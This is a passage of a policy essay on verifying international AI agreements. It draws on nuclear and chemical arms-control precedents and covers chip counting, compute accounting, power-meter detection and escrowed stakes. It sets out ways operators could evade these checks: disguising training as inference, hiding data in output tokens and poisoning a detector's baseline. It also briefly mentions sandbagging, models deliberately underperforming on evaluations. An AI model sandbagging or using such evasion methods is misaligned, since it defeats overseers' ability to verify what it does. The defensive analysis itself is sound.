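New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. The two sides exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved, so inspectors could compare what they found at a base with a recent record. To hide a violation, a state would have had to keep its declarations, its notifications and the weapons at its bases consistent with one another.

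By February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications under New START, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). The treaty allowed 36 inspections a year between them, so 328 is about the full quota for its first nine years. They paused inspections at the end of that period, in March 2020, because of the pandemic.

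Inspections under New START never resumed. When the United States asked to inspect a site in August 2022, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, complaining that travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The United States replied that the treaty allowed exemptions only for specific problems at specific facilities. In November, Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's complaints forum and then refused to set a new date. The United States found Russia in breach in January 2023, and President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States withheld its own data and notifications in response.

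New START expired on February 5, 2026, because the parties had used the one five-year extension it allowed. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that the Kremlin was still complaining in late September that talks had not begun.

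The war in Ukraine probably did more to end the inspections than any flaw in the treaty's text, but the text made them easier to end. A drafter of an AI agreement should limit how long and how widely a party can exempt its sites, and guarantee inspectors visas and transport. The complaints forum should also be able to meet when the accused party stays away.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection right of any of these treaties. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for clarification, and if its doubts remain after 60 days, it can call for a special session of all the parties. It can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in the other state's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But the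 accused state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, which would be enough time to delete a training run's records.

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even over Syria, where investigators have repeatedly found that chemical weapons were used. A US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites within a week of an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead.

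States have several reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and can expect the accused to demand an inspection in return. New START's visits did not imply an accusation, because inspectors made them every year whether or not anyone suspected anything. An AI agreement could treat challenge inspections the same way by giving each party a few visits a year to places of its choice, without requiring it to accuse anyone.

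The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. It has 189 parties but no independent body to check on them, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The Soviet Union joined at the start, then expanded a secret weapons program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the real cause, but the convention gave it no right to visit, and the formal remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the program was from a defector in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

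The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a ban without verification may restrain only states that intend to comply. Inspections might not have worked either, because the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons and a plant can switch between them.

### What 18 visits a year can find

Suppose a treaty covers 100 declared sites, a state is cheating at one of them, and inspectors visit 18 different sites each year, drawn at random from all 100. They have an 18% chance of finding the violation in any given year. Their chance of missing it five years running is 0.82⁵, or 37%, so their chance of finding it within five years is 63%. If they never went back to a site, they would cover 90 of the 100 in five years, but a state could then start cheating at a site after its visit without risking another inspection there.

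The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table below, a "tip" is intelligence that leads inspectors straight to the cheating site, and the chance of getting one in any year is 40%.

| Situation | Found within one year | Found within five years |
|---|---|---|
| One cheating site among the 100 | 18% | 63% |
| The same, but a visit spots the cheating only half the time | 9% | 38% |
| Five cheating sites among the 100 | 64% | 99% |
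| One cheating site, with tips | 51% | 97% |
| One undeclared site, no tips | 0% | 0% |
| One undeclared site, with tips and a right to inspect anywhere | 40% | 92% |

Random visits work well against cheating spread over many sites, but badly when it is confined to one well-chosen site. They never find an undeclared site, however many visits the treaty allows, because inspectors choose from a list of declared ones. A tip can reveal an undeclared site, but it helps inspectors only if they have the right to act on it. Inspectors under New START lacked that right because they could visit only declared facilities.

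The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, holds itself to a higher standard. According to Baker, it aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared facility. Inspectors in the example would need 90 visits a year to have a 90% chance of detection within one year, or 37 a year to have the same chance within five years. The agency also bases the interval between inspections on breakout time, which is how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb, so it checks some material every month and some only once a year.

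That system failed in Iraq because it looked only at declared facilities. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting, and other states discovered how advanced it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit suspected undeclared sites. Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies still seem irreplaceable in finding such sites. Even with the new powers, proving that a state has no undeclared sites is slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had accepted the protocols.

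### The tension between transparency and security

More inspections would raise all these figures, but states often refuse them for reasons other than wanting to cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also give the inspecting side a dangerous military advantage.

Their model shows when a state would keep a promise not to arm if the other side relied on intelligence alone. A secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success would leave the state better off by G than if the deal had collapsed. S is what both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the other side can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses the reward if it succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapons. It also loses it if the attempt fails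 and intelligence detects it, which happens with probability τ. With a discount factor δ, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.3, G = 10, S = 4 and k = 0.5, the right side is 2.2 and the left side is 1.08 + 2.52τ, so intelligence must catch at least 44% of failed attempts. If satellites and spies would catch only 20%, the parties need inspections to make up the difference. But inspectors also learn where the bases are and how well the inspected state could defend them. If that makes an attack attractive enough, the inspecting state will break the deal. In some cases no level of openness is both high enough to prove compliance and low enough to be safe, so the two sides go on arming even though both would prefer to stop.

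Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it no longer had weapons programs to hide, because it believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that time covered battleships and other large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, partly on the grounds that it might expose defense and commercial secrets.

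Negotiators can ease the problem by limiting what inspectors see. At Votkinsk, inspectors saw what left the factory but not how the Soviets built it. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put soft covers over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Political conditions matter too. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that leadership changes and unrest can persuade states that expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification. The INF Treaty fits this account, since the Soviet Union accepted the inspections under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

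The tension between verification and secrecy may be worse for AI. An inspector who reads a developer's training code might learn exactly what a rival needs to catch up, whereas counting warheads under a cover doesn't teach an inspector how to build a better one.

### What carries over to AI

The physical side of AI suits this kind of verification. Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites, so states could declare them, count the chips inside and watch for new ones. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory, in a system like the one at Votkinsk. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, so this would need cooperation from outside the United States and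 mainland China. It would also miss the chips already sold.

Inspectors could use a scanner to tell an SS-20 missile from an SS-25 by a difference of 20 centimeters, but counting chips cannot show whether they are being used to train a banned model. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort, using special hardware that checks the work without exposing it. They are much more doubtful about verifying rules on AI in weapons. Baker is also cautiously optimistic, provided that the AI needs a very large number of chips. That condition becomes less likely to hold each year as training methods become more efficient.

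Random visits would work poorly for AI because training runs are short. If inspectors make 18 visits a year to 100 data centers, they make only four or five during a three-month run, which gives them less than a 5% chance of visiting the right site while the run is underway. Logs could reveal the run afterward, but by then the model would exist. Continuous monitoring of a smaller number of large sites, as at Votkinsk, looks like the better precedent.

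Under the INF Treaty, each side could watch the other destroy its missiles and confirm that they were gone. Watching a developer delete a model is less reassuring, because the developer may have a copy elsewhere and no inspection can prove that it doesn't. Inspectors can therefore verify more easily that nobody is training a dangerous model than that somebody has given one up.

Arms control is also harder when a technology has civilian uses. Most long-range missiles have no civilian purpose, so limiting them cost the economy nothing. AI chips, however, mostly do ordinary commercial work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states that want to restrain a military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to this problem than the missile treaties. It bans weapons but leaves a huge industry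 in place by requiring declarations only for listed chemicals and for production above certain amounts.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for inspecting private property. The missile treaties mostly dealt with military bases, which governments could open to inspectors on their own authority, but companies own most AI data centers. Inspectors under the chemical convention routinely visit private plants, and American law provides for a search warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. Each party to an AI agreement would need a similar law before the first inspection, so that its government has the legal right to give inspectors access to private data centers.

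## Checking chips, training runs and evaluations

A search warrant can get inspectors into a private data center, but computations leave no physical trace for them to measure, whereas uranium enrichment does, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. A party that accepts a compute limit and safety tests therefore needs other evidence for three claims:

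- "These are all our chips."
- "No training run exceeded the limit."
- "We ran this evaluation on the model we actually use."

Scher and Thiergart (2024) organize their survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, around these three goals. They assume the cheater is a state with ample money and expertise, but still think states could verify many agreements at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

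### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centers. Such data centers may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. Chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Verifiers would first take a baseline count of the chips and then monitor them.

The low-tech method is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

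The high-tech method has each chip prove roughly where it is. A server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its response with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. But anyone who extracts the key can put another device near the server to respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, and current chips probably need better defenses against tampering.

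Even a small error in the chip count can leave enough chips for a large training run. If factories delivered a million chips to a country and inspectors can find 98% of them, 20,000 are missing. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, as assumed earlier, those chips would together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours and 10²⁶ in about two months. To keep the breakout time for a 10²⁴ run at a year, inspectors could lose track of only about 30 chips in the whole country, so chip counts alone can't support a limit that strict.

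Cheaters could most easily hide chips before the first count, by buying them through front companies or recording working chips as scrapped. Inspectors can compare factory sales with the chips they find, and ask to see those recorded as scrapped. Export enforcement already gives governments a reason to practice such checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video tours, in which an auditor tells the operator where to point the camera, as relatively established but relatively invasive. Checking whether a buyer's declared use fits its line of business is also established, and isn't invasive. Audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers are still new.

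### Accounting for training runs

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can rule out data centers that could not support a large training run. Operators of the remaining data centers have to explain how they used their chips. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator keeps a registry of its jobs, the verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

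A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 could supply about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but two such months would exceed it, so the verifier has to keep a running total. Ten data centers with the same gap could together exceed the limit in less than a week. Harack and colleagues assume developers will be able to split training across sites with little loss of efficiency, so they want checks on small data centers as well as large ones.

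Scher and Thiergart think one of the most promising defenses is to limit how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer customers' questions, because text takes up little space, but it would struggle to exchange training updates with chips outside it.

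Suppose the outside connection carries 1 megabyte a second, enough for about 250,000 tokens of text. A full update to a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send. Training normally needs many thousands of updates, but developers could compress them or send them less often, so the limit would need regular review. Limiting the connection needs only minor changes to existing technology and does not require inspectors to see any code.

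*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification problem into declared and undeclared computing. For declared work, verifiers have to confirm that the developer described it truthfully and that it obeyed the rules. Because an accurate log can still be incomplete, they also have to establish that known data centers did no undeclared work and that there are no hidden data centers.

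### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can test a log by repeating some of the work in it:

1. During training, the developer saves its code, data, settings and random seeds, along with regular checkpoints (copies of the model as it stands).
2. It immediately sends the verifier a hash of each record. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the record but changes completely if anyone alters it.
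3. Later, the verifier picks some records at random.
4. The developer gives those records to a computing cluster that both sides trust, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
5. The cluster starts from one saved checkpoint, repeats the training steps, and compares its result with the next checkpoint.

The developer has to commit itself before it learns which records the verifier will choose. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar procedure for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune or run a model. Its system, AFTUNE, also saves the values that pass between blocks of the model, so the customer can check a few layers without repeating the whole computation. The repeated work runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change.

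A small random sample of records can be enough to detect misreporting. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are.

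But 0.1% of the work done by 100,000 chips in a large data center over a year is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the draft limit. Finding false records covering 10²⁴ FLOP with the same probability would take about 10,000 checks, assuming every record covers the same amount of work. A cheater could also design code and data to pass a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list tests for this among the unsolved problems.

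The trusted cluster is another obstacle because the developer must believe that it will not leak trade secrets, and the verifier must believe that the developer has not tampered with it. Harack and colleagues propose housing the cluster in a data center that both sides inspect. They also propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centers to supply the cluster with reliable records.

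### Why honest results may not match

Even an honest re-run can give a slightly different answer, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

An AI chip adds many numbers together, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests it handles at once. Changing the order can slightly change the result because of rounding. That difference can change which token a model picks, which affects every later token. In training, the differences carry over from one step to the next. A verifier that demands an exact match may therefore accuse an honest developer of cheating, but tolerating differences makes it easier for a dishonest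 developer to hide something.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with a good replay method, a dishonest operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token of a model's output. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could hide 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every output and runs the chips at full capacity.

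The best remedy is to make the calculation repeat exactly. Chips can already do this if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that does this for a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed. A developer would have to log its software versions and how it grouped requests, and the verifier would need identical chips or an accurate simulation of them. An agreement should require this from the start, because a developer may be unable to reconstruct those details a year later.

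Cankaya and colleagues also propose a gateway to record everything that enters or leaves a data center. The gateway would send the verifier only hashes, and an optical splitter would give the operator a copy of what it sends, so the operator could confirm that nothing else got out. Nobody has built the gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could demonstrate it in a few months. The gateway would make a secretly trained model hard to remove from the data center, but would not directly stop anyone from training one there.

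### What power meters can detect

Verifiers also need to know whether the chips did any work missing from the log. The operator's software can't alter an outside sensor's readings, and researchers tested several such sensors in 2026.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy.

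They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary inference, only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

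*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports about 98% accuracy in detecting training from the chips' own readings, which require no extra sensor. Detection fell to 43% against the hardest disguise tested, and an operator that controls the software could forge the readings.

A detector may not need examples of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the work an operator had declared and set an alarm for anything different. The detector caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But when training made up 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden run entirely and showed no sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to watch those recordings being made, and later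 test the detector with well-disguised training of their own. Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, so the result may not hold in a data center serving many models.

The evidence at that scale so far comes from simulations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, modeled how power draw rises and falls about once a second as chips compute together and then exchange results. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings. An operator could hide up to 73% of those recordings by varying the work in each step enormously, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small training experiments, the variation also raised the compute needed to 1.9–3.7 times the usual amount. Even an imperfect meter could therefore lengthen breakout time considerably.

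Meters are much worse at showing how much hidden work took place, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. On the chip they measured, an operation in a common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules of energy, depending mostly on the numbers involved. A cheat can run its declared work at the low end, while the verifier has to allow for the high end. The spare 1.09 picojoules pay for about two hidden operations in a cheaper format, at 0.51 picojoules each. In general,

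hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare overhead] ÷ r_hidden,

where each r is the energy used per operation and the spare overhead is the uncertainty about what the chip uses when idle. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The table gives the most hidden work that the meter could fail to rule out. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

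| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Power use, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much as real model calculations they measured | 0.071 |
| The chip stayed active throughout | 0.059 |

The first figure exceeds 1 because the format that uses fewer resources also runs faster. This figure is an upper bound, but in staged tests a cheat hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Inspectors cannot yet achieve the bounds in the lower rows because nobody has a deployable way to check an operator's clock speed from outside. Without that check, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. Meters are therefore better suited to warning of possible undeclared training than to proving that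 a developer stayed below a FLOP limit.

### Hardware that can block a violation

All these methods detect a violation as it happens or afterwards, whereas a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would prevent it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a secure processor that monitors the data going into and out of an AI chip and blocks calculations that break the agreed rules. It could stop a training run at a FLOP limit, or refuse to continue until the model had passed an evaluation. The processor would check compliance locally, so the chip would not have to send its owner's secrets to a regulator.

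A sealed enclosure would disable the chip if anyone tried to open it. Manufacturers have protected other security processors with such enclosures for more than 20 years. The parties could change the rules by software update, but only if enough of them approved.

Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A working agreement may take longer, since someone would still have to install this version on a very large number of chips.

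The parties must also trust whoever makes the processor. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey concluding that no single technique can adequately rule out sabotage by a highly capable adversary during design or manufacture. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want the design to be open so that every party can examine it, but the parties could not tell from the design alone whether the factory followed it. Inspectors would have to compare randomly selected finished units with the design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

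The power to block calculations is itself dangerous. If the United States could update the rules alone, it could shut down China's data centers in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But if that gives each rival a veto, neither can tighten an outdated rule without the other's consent.

### Testing the model in use

A developer that wants a reassuring evaluation could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. To guard against this, the parties can have the developer commit to a hash of the model's code and weights (the numbers it learned in training). Evaluators run their tests in a trusted execution environment, which confirms the hash of the model loaded there, and the chips that serve customers confirm the hash of the model they run. If the hashes match, the evaluators tested the model that customers use.

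Nvidia's chips already have security features that could support basic checks. *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's updated outline of Scher and Thiergart's work, warns that these features may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

A hash of a model's weights changes when the developer adjusts even one of them. If the developer updates its model every week, the agreement must either require a new evaluation each time or define how much further training is allowed between evaluations. The tools around the model also affect its results, so the parties should hash the whole system they test.

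Models that a developer uses only internally are the hardest to cover. Confirming that the tested model is the one sold to customers doesn't show whether a stronger model is running on chips the verifier can't observe, so this claim depends on the other two. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. Tests of public models are easier to arrange than tests of secret ones because a rival can buy access like any customer. The rival could also use anonymous accounts to check whether the developer had given its testers a special version.

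Developers will also want to keep their models private, and evaluators their test questions, which cryptography can in principle allow. The legal publication Lawfare describes methods that let one party run agreed code on private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. Zero-knowledge proofs, the strongest kind, still take too much computation for most AI uses, according to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse. For now, a sealed computer that both sides have inspected is more practical.

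Even when evaluators test the right model, their results may be wrong. The model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and Harack and colleagues treat this as an open-ended challenge. MIRI thinks that in 2026 AI abilities are still advancing faster than evaluators can test them, though an agreement that slowed progress might let evaluators catch up.

### Six layers of evidence

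Each of these methods has gaps, so Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. The first three rely on technology and the others on people.

| Layer | What it contributes | Gap in other layers that it covers | Its own weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Detailed logs of what each chip did | Meters and witnesses give only a rough picture | Older chips may need replacing, and suppliers may be untrustworthy |
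| Network taps | Copies of the data passing between chips | The chips' own logs may be false | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power and other physical readings | Logs may leave work out | They need a trusted cluster for analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from people who know of a violation | Devices cover only the places where someone installed them | Few people may know, and those few may be loyal |
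| Interviews | Answers from staff who would not come forward | Whistleblowers have to volunteer | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, spies and cyber operations | The other layers mostly need the accused party's cooperation | Third parties may be unable to check the evidence |

Adding layers helps less if one trick defeats several of them. If each of the six layers independently has a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. A hidden data center full of older chips could avoid the first three, which would reduce the chance to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. When designing an agreement, the parties should ask which layers would still work against each likely method of cheating.

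Whistleblowers are useful because the parties can set up a reporting channel without new technology. Suppose 50 people know of a secret training run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 64%, but it falls to 18% if only ten people know. AI agents may reduce the chance of a report by letting a smaller team carry out the work.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. They may disagree because effectiveness depends on whether the state itself is cheating. An employee can report a company to the government, but someone who reports a secret state project to a foreign inspector may face prison. The agreement therefore needs a confidential channel outside the accused state, an exemption from secrecy laws for reports of violations, and safe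 relocation for people who use the channel. A rival might also send false reports, so a tip should lead to an inspection before any penalty. The United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends whistleblower protections and warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside oversight.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and British researchers, groups the methods differently, into three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews fit naturally under oversight, re-running logged work under proof, and taps or special chips under infrastructure. The researchers stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both the United States and China will take more research and testing.

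The joint authorship may matter as much as the categories, because neither country is likely to trust verification equipment that the other designed alone. Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could develop this equipment together. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo suggests checking a narrow set of claims while keeping model weights, training data and unrelated facilities private. Amodo hosted the chips for both current-sensor experiments described above.

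The two governments could begin with the shared data center. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal, but cannot yet verify detailed rules on data center computing. Building a small trusted cluster together would pool resources in this way, and would provide part of what states need to verify the detailed rules.

### Why research is harder to check

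Even perfect control over compute would not stop research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that a lasting halt to AI development would have to cover algorithms and data as well. The objection is that nobody could enforce such a restriction, because a few people can develop a better training method in an ordinary office, the work may look like permitted research, and the result can fit in an email.

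One reply is that new ideas usually need experiments, which need chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers what computing power the prohibited research would need and lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. Compute records could reveal large experiments, and interviews could reveal teams working on forbidden topics.

This works better for large experiments than for small ones. The 16 unmonitored H100s that the draft agreement allows could run an experiment of 10²¹ FLOP in about 17 hours, or roughly 500 a year. Many methods that work at that size will fail in a frontier model, but a patient state could collect the promising ones and test them in a large model only after it decided to leave the agreement.

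AI might eventually help with the checking. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a model and reveal only the answer to an agreed question. Such a system might also read private research records and report only whether they contained forbidden work. Both sides would first have to trust the system, though, and researchers could still leave their best ideas out of the records.

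Lowering the compute limit over time could offset the gains from better methods without anyone having to police research, though rivals would still dispute how fast the limit should fall. The parties should calculate breakout time on the assumption that a cheater has better methods than anyone has disclosed.

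## Sizing the stake and placing it in escrow

Inspectors will miss some breaches and won't always convince a judge of the ones they find. A party that cheats therefore has some chance of keeping its stake, so the stake has to be larger than what the party could gain by cheating.

Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance that inspectors detect the breach, q the chance that the resolution authority then orders forfeiture, and S the stake. A developer that keeps its promise gets its stake back. One that cheats gains G and expects to lose p × q × S. Cheating doesn't pay if

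p × q × S ≥ G, which rearranges to S ≥ G/(p × q).

Suppose cheating is worth $20 billion, inspectors detect 60% of breaches, and the judge orders forfeiture in 80% of those cases. A cheat then has a 48% chance of losing the stake, so the stake must be at least $41.7 billion to cancel the expected gain. With a stake of only $20 billion, a cheat would still come out $10.4 billion ahead on average.

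For a developer with revenue of $70 billion a year, $41.7 billion is about seven months of revenue, or six years of profit if its profit margin is 10%. A developer with revenue of $5 billion a year could hardly post that much, although it might also have less to gain from cheating.

| Chance of detection | Chance of forfeiture after detection | Stake needed to offset a $20 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
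| 90% | 95% | $23.4 billion |
| 90% | 80% | $27.8 billion |
| 60% | 80% | $41.7 billion |
| 60% | 50% | $66.7 billion |
| 20% | 50% | $200 billion |

Better inspections reduce the stake a developer has to post. Raising the chance of detection from 60% to 90% cuts the stake by $13.9 billion. If the developer would earn six percentage points more a year on that money in its own business than in escrow, it saves about $830 million a year, which it could spend on inspectors.

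Wrongful verdicts raise the required stake. If an honest developer has a chance f of losing its stake by mistake, keeping the promise also has an expected cost, so the condition becomes (p × q − f) × S ≥ G. With f at 2%, the stake rises to $43.5 billion, and an honest developer expects to lose $870 million of it over the life of the agreement. It also gives up about $2.6 billion a year in earnings. A developer will sign only if its rivals' restraint is worth more to it than these costs, which limits the stake anyone can demand.

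G is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but the other parties can reduce it. Suppose they respond to a detected breach by cutting off the cheat's supply of new chips, and this halves its gain. The cheat's expected gain then falls from $20 billion to $14 billion, and a stake of $29.2 billion is enough.

### When the prize is dominance

A state might hope to gain far more than $20 billion by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest analyze this case with a signaling game between two states:

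1. State A expects AI to give it a decisive advantage over State B. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It posts a stake.
2. B sees the stake and decides whether to attack before A becomes too strong. A war is costly for both, and A also loses its stake.
3. If B waits, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against B. An aggressive A gains from doing so but forfeits the stake, while a restrained A has nothing to gain. If A holds back, it recovers the stake.

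An aggressive A will hold back only if the stake is at least as large as its gain from dominance. If the stake is that large, B can safely wait, and either kind of A would rather post the stake than be attacked. This condition is the earlier formula with p and q both equal to 1. If the chance of forfeiture were only 0.48, the stake would have to be more than twice the gain.

The stake works by making aggression unprofitable. B can't tell from the stake which kind of government it faces, because an aggressive government would post it too. Spending a lot of money just to show good faith would not work, because an aggressive government gains more from avoiding an early war and would match whatever a restrained one spent.

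Patell and Guest also consider a restrained government that may turn aggressive after B has decided to wait. If B cannot count on the stake to restrain an aggressive government, it will wait only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm of war divided by the harm of being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, B will attack when that chance is above 10%. The parties should therefore make the stake large enough to restrain the most aggressive government likely to hold office during the agreement. They should also return a party's stake if the other attacks first, a rule that is not in the model.

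Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow: the size of the stake, theft and the release date. To keep rapid growth from making the stake trivial, they suggest posting things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts, or increasing the stake as the economy grows. A dominant state might take its stake back by force. If the holder can destroy the stake as soon as an attack begins, the aggressor has to strike its rival and the holder at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

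The release date is a problem because a state could wait until it has its stake back and then attack. Patell and Guest's main answer is to post something that the owner can leave in escrow indefinitely and still use.

### What to post

Their candidate for the stake is computing power. The United States could house many AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a $41.7 billion stake would be about 1.3 million chips.

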